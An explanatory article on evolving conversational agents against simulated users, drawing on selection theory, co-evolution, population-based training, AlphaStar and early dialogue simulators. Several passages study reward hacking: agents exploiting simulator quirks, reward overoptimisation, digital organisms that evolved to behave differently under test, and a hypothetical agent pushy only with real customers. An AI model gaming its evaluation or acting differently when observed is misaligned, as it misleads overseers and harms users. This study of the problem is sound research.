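# Evolving conversational agents against simulated human partners

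## Background: how selection acts on conversational agents

A conversational agent is a computer program that converses with a person by speech or text. Some agents provide company, while others complete tasks such as changing a flight or handling a return. Most agents built today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text, which writes its replies a word or part of a word at a time. Developers improve an agent by measuring how its conversations went and changing it accordingly, which takes far more conversations than people will readily supply. Gao, Galley and Li (2018) already listed the expense of training with real users as an obstacle in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, a survey written before language models dominated the field. Developers therefore often have a second program, called a simulated user or simulator, play the person. The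 simulator is now usually a language model too.

Selection is one way to improve agents through conversations with simulated users. A developer makes many variants of an agent, has each talk to simulated users, scores the results, drops the variants with poor scores and copies the good ones with small changes. After some rounds, the surviving variants usually score much better than the first ones. Whether they also serve people better depends on how much of the score came from real ability rather than peculiarities of the simulator.

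### A population of customer-service agents

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle returns and changes to orders. Its developers write 100 variants that use the same language model but have different standing instructions. One variant asks for the order number straight away, while another first repeats the complaint. Every variant then serves the same 200 simulated customers. A language model plays each customer from a brief that the agent never sees. In one brief, the customer wants to swap a kettle for the cordless model and will take a refund only if the swap is impossible. The agent can look up and change orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final state and marks the case as a success or a failure.

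A variant's fitness is its share of successes. The developers delete the 75 variants with the lowest fitness, keep the other 25 and make three altered copies of each, which brings the population back to 100 for the next round.

*τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, works much like this, but without the culling and copying. GPT-4 plays the customer, working from the conversation so far and an instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent's reward for a case is 1 if the final database exactly matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contained all the necessary information, and 0 otherwise. An agent that issues the right refund but leaves out a figure the customer needed therefore gets 0. The test covers a shop and an airline, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses it as a case study because it combines simulator,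 agent and automatic reward in one loop. Auditors found faults in some of the original tasks and rewards, and *ARGUS* (2026) uses τ³-Bench, a corrected version of the test's successor. When a conversation has no end state that a program can check, the fitness score can come from a judge model, a language model that reads the transcript and grades it.

### Variation, heredity and differential propagation

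The shop's developers have deliberately set up the conditions for evolution. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). As long as all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that the argument works with any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural inheritance, and does not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

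The shop's procedure fails if any of the conditions is missing. If all 100 variants had the same instructions, their scores would differ only by luck and the cull would change nothing. If the copies did not resemble their parents, perhaps because copying changed them too drastically, each round would lose the gains of the last. And if the developers deleted 75 variants at random, the population would drift without direction, apart from any bias in the copying itself. For example, a language model that rewrites instructions may make them a little longer every time. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a random cull of this kind alongside their selected populations to distinguish such a bias from selection.

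None of the three conditions concerns what an agent intends or knows. Suppose one variant opens by demanding the order number, e-mail address, item, reason for the return and preferred replacement in a single message. A simulated customer has these facts in its brief and recites them. The variant succeeds and leaves more copies, without any plan to do so.

### What a copy inherits

The simplest thing for a language-model agent to inherit is its prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. A mutation is then a rewording of the prompt, and another language model can write it. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support system whose developers evolve prompts this way. Prompts take very little storage, and a person can read the evolved versions.

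An agent can also pass on its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) added random noise to every weight of language models with up to eight billion weights, and found good solutions with only 30 noisy models per round. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks of a few million weights or fewer, and researchers had long assumed that random changes would be a hopeless way to search billions of weights.

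An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen, so evolving adapters takes fewer resources than evolving whole models. *PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) gives every member of a population its own adapter of tens of megabytes, on top of one shared model of tens of gigabytes. Within seconds, a program can mutate an adapter by adding noise or blanking out some of its components, or cross two parents by taking some layers from each. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the adapter's weights as an individual's genes.

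Agents that keep training between rounds of selection also pass on everything they have learned so far, which animals cannot do through their genes. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) train eight learners in parallel. A learner that has fallen far behind copies the weights of a better one and the current state of its optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. It then takes each training setting, such as the learning rate, from either its own settings or the better learner's with equal probability, and random mutation changes some of them.

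### Reinforcement learning and evolution

Reinforcement learning is the more common way to fine-tune a language model on a score. As Gao and colleagues describe it for dialogue, the agent at each turn is in some state (the conversation so far and what the agent has gathered of the user's goal), takes an action (its reply), and eventually receives a reward, for instance for completing the task in few turns. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training involves a single agent, which tries out different replies and has its policy adjusted so that replies followed by high reward become more likely.

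In the shop, no variant needs to change during its lifetime. The developers test whole agents, and the set of agents in the population changes from round to round. The random variation is in the instructions that produce an agent's words, whereas a reinforcement learner varies the words themselves.

Evolution strategies, the method of Qiu and colleagues, lie somewhere in between. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes them as aiming at maximum reward, just like reinforcement learning, but searching directly among the model's parameters. In each round a program makes $N$ noisy copies of one model, scores them, and shifts the model's weights towards the noise that went with high scores:

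$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights, $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $R_n$ is that copy's score after rescaling to a mean of zero, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update adds each copy's noise to the weights in proportion to its rescaled score, rather than keeping any copy whole.

Evolution needs only one score for a whole conversation. This suits dialogue, where often only the outcome shows whether the agent did well, and where reinforcement learning has to determine which of several hundred words led to the reward. Qiu and colleagues also report that, when training models to answer concisely, evolution strategies exploited flaws in the reward less often than reinforcement learning did. They attribute this to evolution strategies optimising the average score of many models with slightly different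 weights, so that a trick that depends on one exact setting of the weights adds little to the average. This is plausible, but the experiment had no simulated user, and a trick that works across all the nearby models would still raise the average.

Reinforcement learning and selection favour much the same behaviour. If simulated customers recite their details on demand, reinforcement learning makes an opening that demands those details more likely, and selection copies the variants that use it. Developers can also combine the two methods. Xu and colleagues run reinforcement learning inside a selection loop and keep two scores separate. Their program trains each learner using the reward, which scores a single attempt. It chooses which learners copy which using fitness, a learner's result on a separate set of validation tasks. Because small validation sets give noisy results, the program replaces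 a learner only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best one by more than a set margin.

### Two meanings of "population"

The shop's 100 variants form a learner population, a set of agents that compete for a place in the next round. Its customers can form a partner population if they differ in patience or manner, or run on different language models. A developer could train a single agent against all of these customers without deleting or copying any agents. "Population-based training" originally meant that many learners train in parallel while weak ones copy strong ones, and Xu and colleagues use the term this way. Some papers on dialogue instead use it for training one agent with many partners. That agent may well improve, but no selection among agents takes place.

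Selection can also act on the partners. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) evolves a program that generates personas for simulated users, and scores each version of the program on how human-like and varied its personas are. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), the agent stays fixed while the simulated user's prompts evolve against it, so the simulated users compete and the agent is part of their environment. When both sides change in response to each other, the process is called co-evolution. In work by Castanyer and colleagues, four "teachers" write programming problems and four "students" try to solve them. A teacher's reward rises with its student's failure rate, but is zero for a problem the student never solves, which removes the incentive to write impossible problems.

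### Selection on an imperfect score

In the shop example, suppose a variant's score is the sum of its true quality, which is how well it would do with people, and a simulator-specific advantage, which is whatever it gains or loses only with these simulated customers. The opening that demands five facts at once owes its success to this advantage, since many real shoppers do not have their order number to hand. Suppose also that both parts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) across the population, that they are independent, so knowing a variant's quality does not help predict its advantage, and that copies inherit both in full.

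Animal breeders have a formula for what happens next. It starts from the selection intensity, which measures how far the survivors' average score lies above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations of the score. With normally distributed scores and a large population it depends only on the fraction kept. For the top 25% it is 1.271, according to the table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, from Dutch teaching material on animal breeding. Dekkers, in *Basic Principles of Response to Selection*, derives the gain in any trait that has a straight-line relation to the score. Call the intensity $i$, the variance of true quality $V_Q$ and the variance of the simulator-specific advantage $V_E$. The survivors' scores exceed the average by $i\sqrt{V_Q+V_E}$. Of every point by which a variant's score exceeds the average, true quality accounts on average for the fraction $V_Q/(V_Q+V_E)$. Multiplying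 the two gives

$$\text{gain in true quality} = i\,\frac{V_Q}{\sqrt{V_Q+V_E}}$$

or, in words, intensity times the variance of the component, divided by the standard deviation of the score. With $V_E$ on top of the fraction, the same formula gives the gain in simulator-specific advantage.

| Variance of true quality | Variance of simulator-specific advantage | Rise in mean score | Rise in true quality | Rise in simulator-specific advantage |
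|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.84 | 0.57 | 2.27 |

When true quality and exploitation of the simulator both have a variance of 1, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.41 and rises by 1.80, while true quality rises by 0.90. When the variance in exploitation is 4, the score rises by 2.84 but true quality by only 0.57. A developer who watched only the score would think the second run was better, though it improved true quality by over a third less. The problem comes from the spread of the advantage across variants, not its average. If the simulator raised every variant's score by the same amount, the cull would still pick the right agents.

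Another version of the formula uses the measured correlation between score and quality. The gain is the intensity times this correlation times the standard deviation of quality. *OptAgent* (2025), which evolves rewritten search queries for online shopping and scores them with simulated agents, reports a correlation of 0.552 between those scores and human judgements. If the normal model held there, keeping the top quarter would raise quality by about 0.70 standard deviations, compared with 1.27 if the scores tracked quality perfectly.

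Full heredity is an idealisation, because a variant's measured score includes luck that its copies do not inherit. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, states that, for clones, the response to selection equals the survivors' lead in score times the heritable share of the variance. In the case where true quality and simulator-specific advantage each have a variance of 1, adding luck with a variance of 2 gives the survivors a lead of 2.54. Their exact copies, tested afresh, lead by 1.27, of which 0.64 is true quality. Longer tests reduce the luck but not the simulator-specific advantage, which returns in every conversation with the same simulator. Averaging over several simulators with different quirks can reduce that advantage.

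Small populations weaken selection a little. With Dekkers's correction, keeping two learners out of eight gives an intensity of about 1.14, not 1.27. The formula also covers only one round of selection. Keeping only the top quarter reduces the variance of the score among the survivors to about 24% of its previous value, and Walsh warns that selection among clones slows down in later generations for this reason. Further progress depends on mutation to supply new differences. If random rewordings are more likely to find ways to please the simulator than ways to help a customer, the new variance will mostly be in how well the agents please the simulator.

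Much of the optimism depends on the assumption of normal distributions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that ever harder selection raises expected true value without limit if the error in a score is independent of true value, extreme errors are rare enough (rarer than under any exponential curve), and true value has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law, under which extreme values are much more common, the score and the goal can become negatively correlated as selection hardens, and it is then better to stop. In the shop, this would mean that the very best scores nearly always belonged to variants with an abnormally strong influence on the simulator.

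Quality and advantage may also be correlated. Selection shifts a trait's mean by the trait's covariance with relative fitness (LibreTexts, *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*), so if quality and advantage have covariance $C$, the numerator of the fraction becomes $V_Q + C$ and the variance of the score becomes $V_Q + V_E + 2C$. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats this case with normal distributions and finds that the true goal still grows under selection, by a factor that depends on the covariance. However, a strongly negative covariance makes that factor negative. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, keeping the top quarter raises the score by 1.80, as in the case of equal variances, but lowers true quality by 0.45. The demanding opening could have this effect if the message that draws every fact out of a simulated customer makes real customers leave.

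*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the simple model against data by training language models on a learned reward, with a separate "gold" reward standing in for the truth. If the learned reward were the truth plus independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising with the learned one, only more slowly. Instead, it rose and then fell. The paper concludes that either the noise violates the assumptions or something else is at work, and suggests that the main cause is probably that training pushes the language models' answers outside the range on which the reward was fitted. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward's training data, the learned reward keeps rising with length after the extra words have stopped helping.

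## Evolution and population-based training before language-model agents, from 1990

### Sorting networks against evolving tests

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved programs together with the tests that scored them. The programs were sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted in three steps, by comparing the first and second positions, then the second and third, then the first and second again. Without the last step, the network fails on only two of the six possible orders, 3-2-1 and 2-3-1, so a tester who tried only the other four would think it correct.

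Hillis tried to evolve networks that sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best known network had 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 by 1969. His program kept 65,536 networks on a grid and scored each by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly. In each generation, it dropped the worse half, let neighbours exchange parts, and made about one random change per thousand sites. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons. Every network had started with 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share, so evolution only had to find the rest.

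Two things held the population back. Within a few generations nearly all the networks passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer separated good networks from better ones. The population also settled on decent solutions that no small change could improve. An online shop that evolves its agents against the same 200 simulated customers every round would run into both problems.

Hillis then added a second population, the "parasites". Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs at one place on the grid. A network scored by sorting the inputs of its local parasite, and the parasite scored one point for every input the network got wrong. With parasites, the best network had 61 comparisons.

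The evolving test inputs, called parasites, helped because those that exposed a weakness shared by many networks multiplied, and the common solution lost its advantage. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites kept changing after tens of thousands. Testing also took less computation, because inputs that every network could sort died out and a few hard ones could replace a large sample.

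It is unclear how much of the gain came from evolving the tests and how much from just changing them. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but described only the evolving version in detail. A developer whose agents have stopped improving might therefore try rotating the simulated customers before evolving them as a second population.

### How co-evolution fails

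Hillis's results were encouraging, but many later attempts at such arms races stalled. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, looked for the reasons in games simple enough to show each player's true quality. A player is a number or a list of numbers, and higher is better, but selection depends only on who wins.

Noble describes these experiments in a university lecture, *Co-evolutionary Design II*. The basic game has two populations of 25 players. Each player is a number from 0 to 100 and plays against 15 players from the other population. Both populations climb to the maximum.

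When each player meets only one opponent, the race keeps breaking down through loss of gradient, also called disengagement. Suppose the players in one population lie between 60 and 70 and those in the other between 40 and 50. Every player in the first population beats its opponent, so all scores within each population are equal and selection cannot favor one player over another. *Caring versus Sharing* describes how the populations then drift at random. Most random changes make players near the top of the scale worse.

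One remedy is to make the tests less harsh. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) applied this to sorting networks, and its results suggest that it helps. In Noble's account, a parasite should score for distinguishing good hosts from bad ones rather than for beating them all. Castanyer and colleagues use a similar rule, under which a programming teacher gets no reward for a problem the student never solves. Simulated users that train alongside agents can fail in the same way as overly harsh tests if nothing limits their difficulty.

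A change to the rules produces overspecialisation. Each player is now a list of ten numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher value on the number where the two differ most. For example, with only three numbers, a specialist with 10, 3 and 3 beats an all-rounder with 6, 6 and 6, because they differ by 4 on the first number and by 3 on the others. Noble reports that the populations concentrated on a few numbers at a time and never produced a true all-rounder.

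Cycling appears when the number on which two players are *closest* decides. Take three players with two numbers each:

- A has 1 and 6
- B has 4 and 5
- C has 2 and 4

A and B are closest on the second number, where A wins 6 to 5. B and C are also closest on the second number, where B wins 5 to 4. But A and C are closest on the first number, where C wins 2 to 1. A population can therefore move from C to B to A and back to C, winning at every step. In Noble's lecture, true quality sometimes fell in this game even though selection was working normally.

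Wins against current opponents cannot show whether a population is improving, because two populations may each win about half their contests whether they are improving at the same pace or cycling through the same strategies. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure, such as a fixed set of opponents that neither population has trained against. For conversational agents, a cross-simulator test can partly serve this purpose, but performance with people is the measure that ultimately matters.

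Noble also passes on a suggestion for engineers that a population adapting to many different opponents tends to produce more robust solutions than one competing against a single opponent.

### Population-based training

Hillis's networks changed only when the program copied them. Neural networks can also learn between rounds of copying, and Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, built a method around this. They wanted to tune the settings of training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The best value often changes as training goes on. In their experiments with games, the procedure ran as follows:

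1. Start between 10 and 80 learners with different settings and train them all in parallel by reinforcement learning.
2. Measure each learner's fitness at intervals, as its average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. Once a learner has trained for long enough since its last change (one to ten million game steps), compare it with the others. If it is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a random learner from the top 20%.
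4. Multiply each copied setting by either 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random.
5. Go back to training, and at the end keep the learner with the highest fitness.

The learners train asynchronously, so the whole procedure takes about as long as one training run. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested a version in which a learner is compared with one other, chosen at random, and copies it only if a statistical test shows that the other is better.

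A toy problem in the paper shows why copying helps. The aim is to maximise

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$$

starting from $\theta_0 = \theta_1 = 0.9$, where $Q$ is −0.42. One learner's training signal covers only $\theta_0$ and the other's covers only $\theta_1$. Working alone, each can bring its own number to zero and no more, which gives 1.2 − 0.81, or about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the better one's numbers every four steps and then slightly changes its direction of search, progress on one number reaches a learner that can improve the other, and the pair gets to the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain in this example comes from the copying and little from the changed directions.

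The largest test in a 3D world used 40 learners on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of navigation and memory tasks. With population-based training, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% when 40 learners trained for as long with random settings and no copying. Copying weights alone or tuning settings alone helped less than doing both. On Atari games, populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while 20 to 40 learners were enough for consistent gains. Xu and colleagues use eight learners for language models, which is within the range where Jaderberg and colleagues found these weaker results, although a result from Atari may not carry over.

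If one learner stumbles on a rewarding part of a game, copying soon spreads the discovery to the others, which Jaderberg and colleagues count among the method's strengths. With simulated users, this can also be a weakness, because a learner that stumbles on a quirk of the simulator will pass that on too.

Their experiment with image generators used one image classifier to measure fitness and a different one for the main reported result, so that selection would not act directly on the reported score. The score used for selection rose from 6.39 with the best conventional training to 6.80, and the reported score rose from 6.45 to 6.89. The gain carried over in full, but the two scores measure nearly the same thing. Simulated users and real customers may have much less in common, so gains with one may not carry over as well to the other.

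The method's main weakness is that it favours changes that improve the score soonest. Lowering the learning rate, for example, often improves the score at once but slows later learning, so the change can spread too early. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) argues that this makes the method end up behind a good hand-tuned schedule. In English-to-German translation, however, Jaderberg and colleagues used it to beat a heavily tuned schedule slightly, scoring 22.65 against 22.30 on the test set by a standard measure of translation quality.

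### The AlphaStar league

The learners in these experiments compete for places but never play each other. When learners do play each other, cycling is again a danger. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes the company's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains against its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, each time forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. A common fix is to train against a mixture of all past versions, but DeepMind found that this alone did not produce strong StarCraft players.

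Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, instead trained a league of twelve agents with different jobs.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Past versions of all agents, and current main agents | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents | To find flaws in the main agents |
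| League exploiters | 6 | Past versions of all agents | To find flaws that the whole league shares |

From time to time, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league, which had grown to almost 900 players when training ended after 44 days. The more often a past version beats a main agent, the more often the two are matched. The main agent therefore plays few games against opponents it has mastered, and plays more against any it forgets how to beat. Both kinds of exploiter periodically restart from a network trained only to imitate human games, which encourages them to find new strategies.

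An exploiter can be a poor player overall, relying on a trick that most opponents would punish. If the trick works against a main agent, though, the main agent gets the practice it needs. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by using particular strategies against that player.

Reinforcement learning improved each main agent against a population of partners that grew and responded to it. The main agents did not compete for their places, and none was replaced by a copy of another. A later method, fictitious co-play, uses past versions of agents as team-mates rather than opponents.

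The final agents played anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The version trained only to imitate human games ranked above 84%. In smaller experiments, plain self-play also produced strong agents, but they lost more often to their own past versions. Two trends during league training suggest that the agents were making real progress rather than cycling through strategies. The main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents did better against a separate set of agents trained to follow particular human strategies.

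Human data played a large part in this. DeepMind thought there was almost no chance of finding successful strategies without it, since an agent has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. All the agents began by imitating people, and reinforcement learning penalized them for moving away from that starting point. This probably kept the league's style of play close enough to human play for the agents' skill to carry over to games against people. The anonymous games did not show what would happen if people could play the same agent repeatedly and study it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, could still see weaknesses in its play.

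### Digital organisms that behaved differently under test

Selection can also produce unwelcome surprises without an arms race. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers, including one from Charles Ofria about digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Performing certain tasks lets an organism run its code faster, and therefore copy itself faster. Nobody assigns it a fitness score, but faster copiers leave more descendants.

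Ofria was studying how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations and did not want them to get faster at copying themselves during the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They therefore survived the test and copied quickly in the main environment. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but the rates kept rising because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that increased their speed, and one that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

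Fast copying produced more descendants in the main environment but led to deletion in the test. An organism that copied quickly in the main environment and slowly in the test therefore left more descendants than one that was fast in both or slow in both. While the inputs differed, organisms could use them to distinguish the two environments. After Ofria matched the inputs, an organism could still copy slowly in the test and quickly afterwards by chance. The risk was worth taking because a mutant faced the test only once, while faster copying produced more descendants in every later generation. Suppose an organism has a 50% chance of passing and afterwards leaves 10% more descendants per generation than its rivals. If no further mutations intervene, its lineage makes up for the risk within eight generations.

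Ofria finally solved the problem by removing the separate test. The system tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism in the main environment that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The shop with its simulated customers has only half of this arrangement, because it selects variants only in simulation. It would have both halves if its developers deleted variants that pushed extra purchases in test conversations, but made more copies of those that sold the most to real customers. A variant that was pushy only with real customers would then do best. This could happen if any difference between the two kinds of conversation affected the variant's behaviour in that way.

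Unintended patterns can also spoil experiments with a single environment. In another of the anecdotes, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the two always alternated. The networks that evolved ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a collection of "greatest hits", so the stories show that selection can produce such results but not how often it does.

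### Arms races with a language model as the mutator

Most of these systems mutated code, weights or settings at random. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make the changes instead. It evolved programs, called warriors, that play Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share one computer memory and try to crash each other. For each mutation, GPT-4.1 mini received a warrior's code and a short manual for the game's programming language, with instructions to modify the code in ways that might improve its play.

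Random mutation works poorly in such a language because most random changes break the program. A language model starts with some information about what working code looks like. Kumar and colleagues did not run random mutation for comparison, so their experiment does not show how much the model adds. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which has language models rewrite whole game strategies of 500 to 1,700 lines, gives a better idea of the possible benefit. Some of the evolved programs contained parts that the starting programs lacked, such as a search that looks several moves ahead. Random edits would be very unlikely to produce a working search like this.

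Without selection, the language model played Core War poorly. A warrior it wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of human-designed warriors on average, and the best of eight attempts together beat 22.1%. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate evolution against each of 294 human warriors. For 89.1% of them, at least one evolved warrior could win. Evolution had 1,000 attempts per opponent, though, so some of this advantage came from trying more often.

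Overspecialisation was as clear here as in the number games. The evolved warriors did well as a group, but on average each one beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human designs.

In the full Digital Red Queen method, each round evolves a warrior to do well in a battle with a growing list of opponents, the frozen champions of earlier rounds. Within a round, the program preserves variety by grouping warriors according to how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeping the best in each group. Search worked less well when Kumar and colleagues removed this grouping.

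The researchers ran the method 96 times from different starting warriors. On average, later champions beat or tied with more of the human-written warriors they had never faced, and one strong champion did so against 84.5% of them. Sakana AI, the company behind much of the work, notes in its summary, *Digital Red Queen*, that the method does this without optimising directly against the large set of human programs used for testing. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against different opponents, though not in their code. This tendency was weak and showed up only across many runs.

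In Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues measured cycling by counting groups of three champions in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Training warriors against up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of such groups by 77% but did not eliminate them. Some of the added stability is built into the method, because by the tenth round the newest champion is only one of ten opponents and has little effect on selection. The older champions also cannot respond to the newcomer, so Digital Red Queen does not meet the definition of co-evolution in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that traces the idea back to Hillis. Kumar and colleagues leave to future work the case in which many warriors adapt at the same time.

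## Dialogue systems trained on simulated users and on copies of themselves, 1997–2020

A developer can have a computer sort numbers or play StarCraft as often as they like, but a conversational agent needs a partner to talk to. Designers of spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services that book flights, faced this problem long before language models. They first used simulated users as partners, and later also used copies of the agent itself. Most of them improved a single agent by reinforcement learning rather than evolving a population. Both approaches share the same difficulty, because the agent's score comes from an artificial partner.

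### From recorded calls to simulated callers

The core of a spoken dialogue system is its strategy, which determines what to ask for next and when to check that the system has heard correctly. Even small choices involve trade-offs. The system can confirm a city explicitly by asking the caller whether New York is right, but this takes an extra turn. It can instead confirm the city implicitly by including it in the next question, such as "What date do you want to go to New York?" This saves a turn but makes a misheard city harder to correct.

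Designers traditionally wrote a few strategies by hand and tried each on real callers. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes this as slow and expensive, since it usually takes many callers to show which of two strategies is better.

Reinforcement learning could search for a dialogue strategy automatically, but it needed a precise description of the task. In 2000, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert described dialogue as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so the system can ignore how the conversation reached that point. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues applied the idea to flight booking, where the system needs to know the departure and destination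 cities, the date and the time.

- The state records whether each detail is unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states.
- In one action, the system can ask for each detail, confirm it explicitly, confirm it implicitly or leave it out. That makes 4⁴ − 1 = 255 combinations, plus hanging up.
- The reward is −1 for every action and +20 for a conversation that ends with all four details confirmed.

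If the caller answers everything, a system that asks for all four details at once, confirms them together and hangs up earns 17 points. One that asks for and confirms each detail separately needs nine actions and earns 11.

The program keeps a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each turn, it moves the estimate towards the reward $r$ it has just received plus the best estimate for the new state $s'$:

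$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, and $\gamma$, which was 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Eventually the system picks the action with the highest value.

With 81 states and 256 actions, there are 20,736 values to estimate, although Schatzmann and colleagues ruled out pointless actions such as confirming an unknown detail. Training took 100,000 cycles, but they had recordings of only 697 conversations with 97 people. More recordings would not have fully solved the problem, because a recording shows only how callers reacted to the strategy in use at the time. A simulated caller can react to any strategy, but real callers might not react the same way.

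Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the simplest simulated caller in 1997, originally for evaluating systems. Their bigram model counts how often each kind of reply followed each kind of system turn in recorded dialogues, and replies with the same frequencies. It has no memory and no goal, so it may request a flight to Boston in one turn and to Denver in the next. Levin's later model allows only sensible pairs of question and answer. When the system requests a detail, for example, the model uses one probability for whether the caller gives it and others for how many extra details the caller adds. Olivier Pietquin's model adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction.

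### The first cross-simulator tests

Research groups usually tested a strategy on the simulator that had trained it. Schatzmann and colleagues trained one strategy on each of three simulators, then tested each strategy on the other simulators. A conversation scored 25 points for each detail the system obtained and 25 for each it confirmed, minus one point per system action.

The strategy trained on the bigram simulator averaged 129.9 points when tested on that simulator, 20% more than the best of four hand-written systems, which scored 108.2. On Pietquin's simulator, it averaged only 62.9. The hand-written systems were scored with real callers, so part of the 20% lead came from the simulated callers being easier.

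The bigram strategy failed because in many states it only confirmed details implicitly and asked for nothing else. The bigram simulator replied to such turns because its training data included recorded replies to turns that contained an implicit confirmation. Real callers often have nothing to add when the detail is right. The other two simulators reflected this, so with them the system could spend several turns trying to confirm a detail without getting a reply.

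Strategies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models still did well with the bigram simulator. But all three strategies scored about the same with it, so a developer who tested only with that simulator could not have spotted the bad one.

All three strategies also opened by asking for all four details at once. In an average state they requested over 90% of the missing details, while the hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43%. Schatzmann and colleagues expected so many questions to cause recognition errors and make real callers hang up, but none of the simulators reproduced these effects. Asking the online shop's simulated customers for five facts at the start works for the same reason. Swapping simulators could not reveal the problem because all three were too cooperative in the same way.

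To evaluate the strategies without a simulator, the researchers checked whether the recorded conversations closest to a learned strategy had gone better. The correlation was highest for the strategy trained on Pietquin's model (0.28), followed by those trained on Levin's model (0.21) and the bigram model (0.16). This weakly supports the ranking of the three, but none of the recorded systems had overloaded callers to the same degree, so the recordings were a poor test of that behavior.

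### A simulated user with an agenda

A caller with a specific goal behaves more consistently than one who replies at random. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave the simulated user a hidden goal and an agenda, a stack of things it still had to say.

In their example the goal is to find a central bar that serves beer, and to learn its name, address and phone number. The program first turns each part of the goal into a move and stacks the moves in order of priority, with a goodbye at the bottom. The conversation then goes as follows:

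1. The system greets the user. The simulator takes the top two moves off the stack and asks for a bar that serves beer. The location stays on the stack.
2. The system takes this to mean a wine bar and asks about the price range. Two new moves go on the stack, a correction on top and a wish for somewhere cheap below it. The simulator uses only the correction and asks for beer again.
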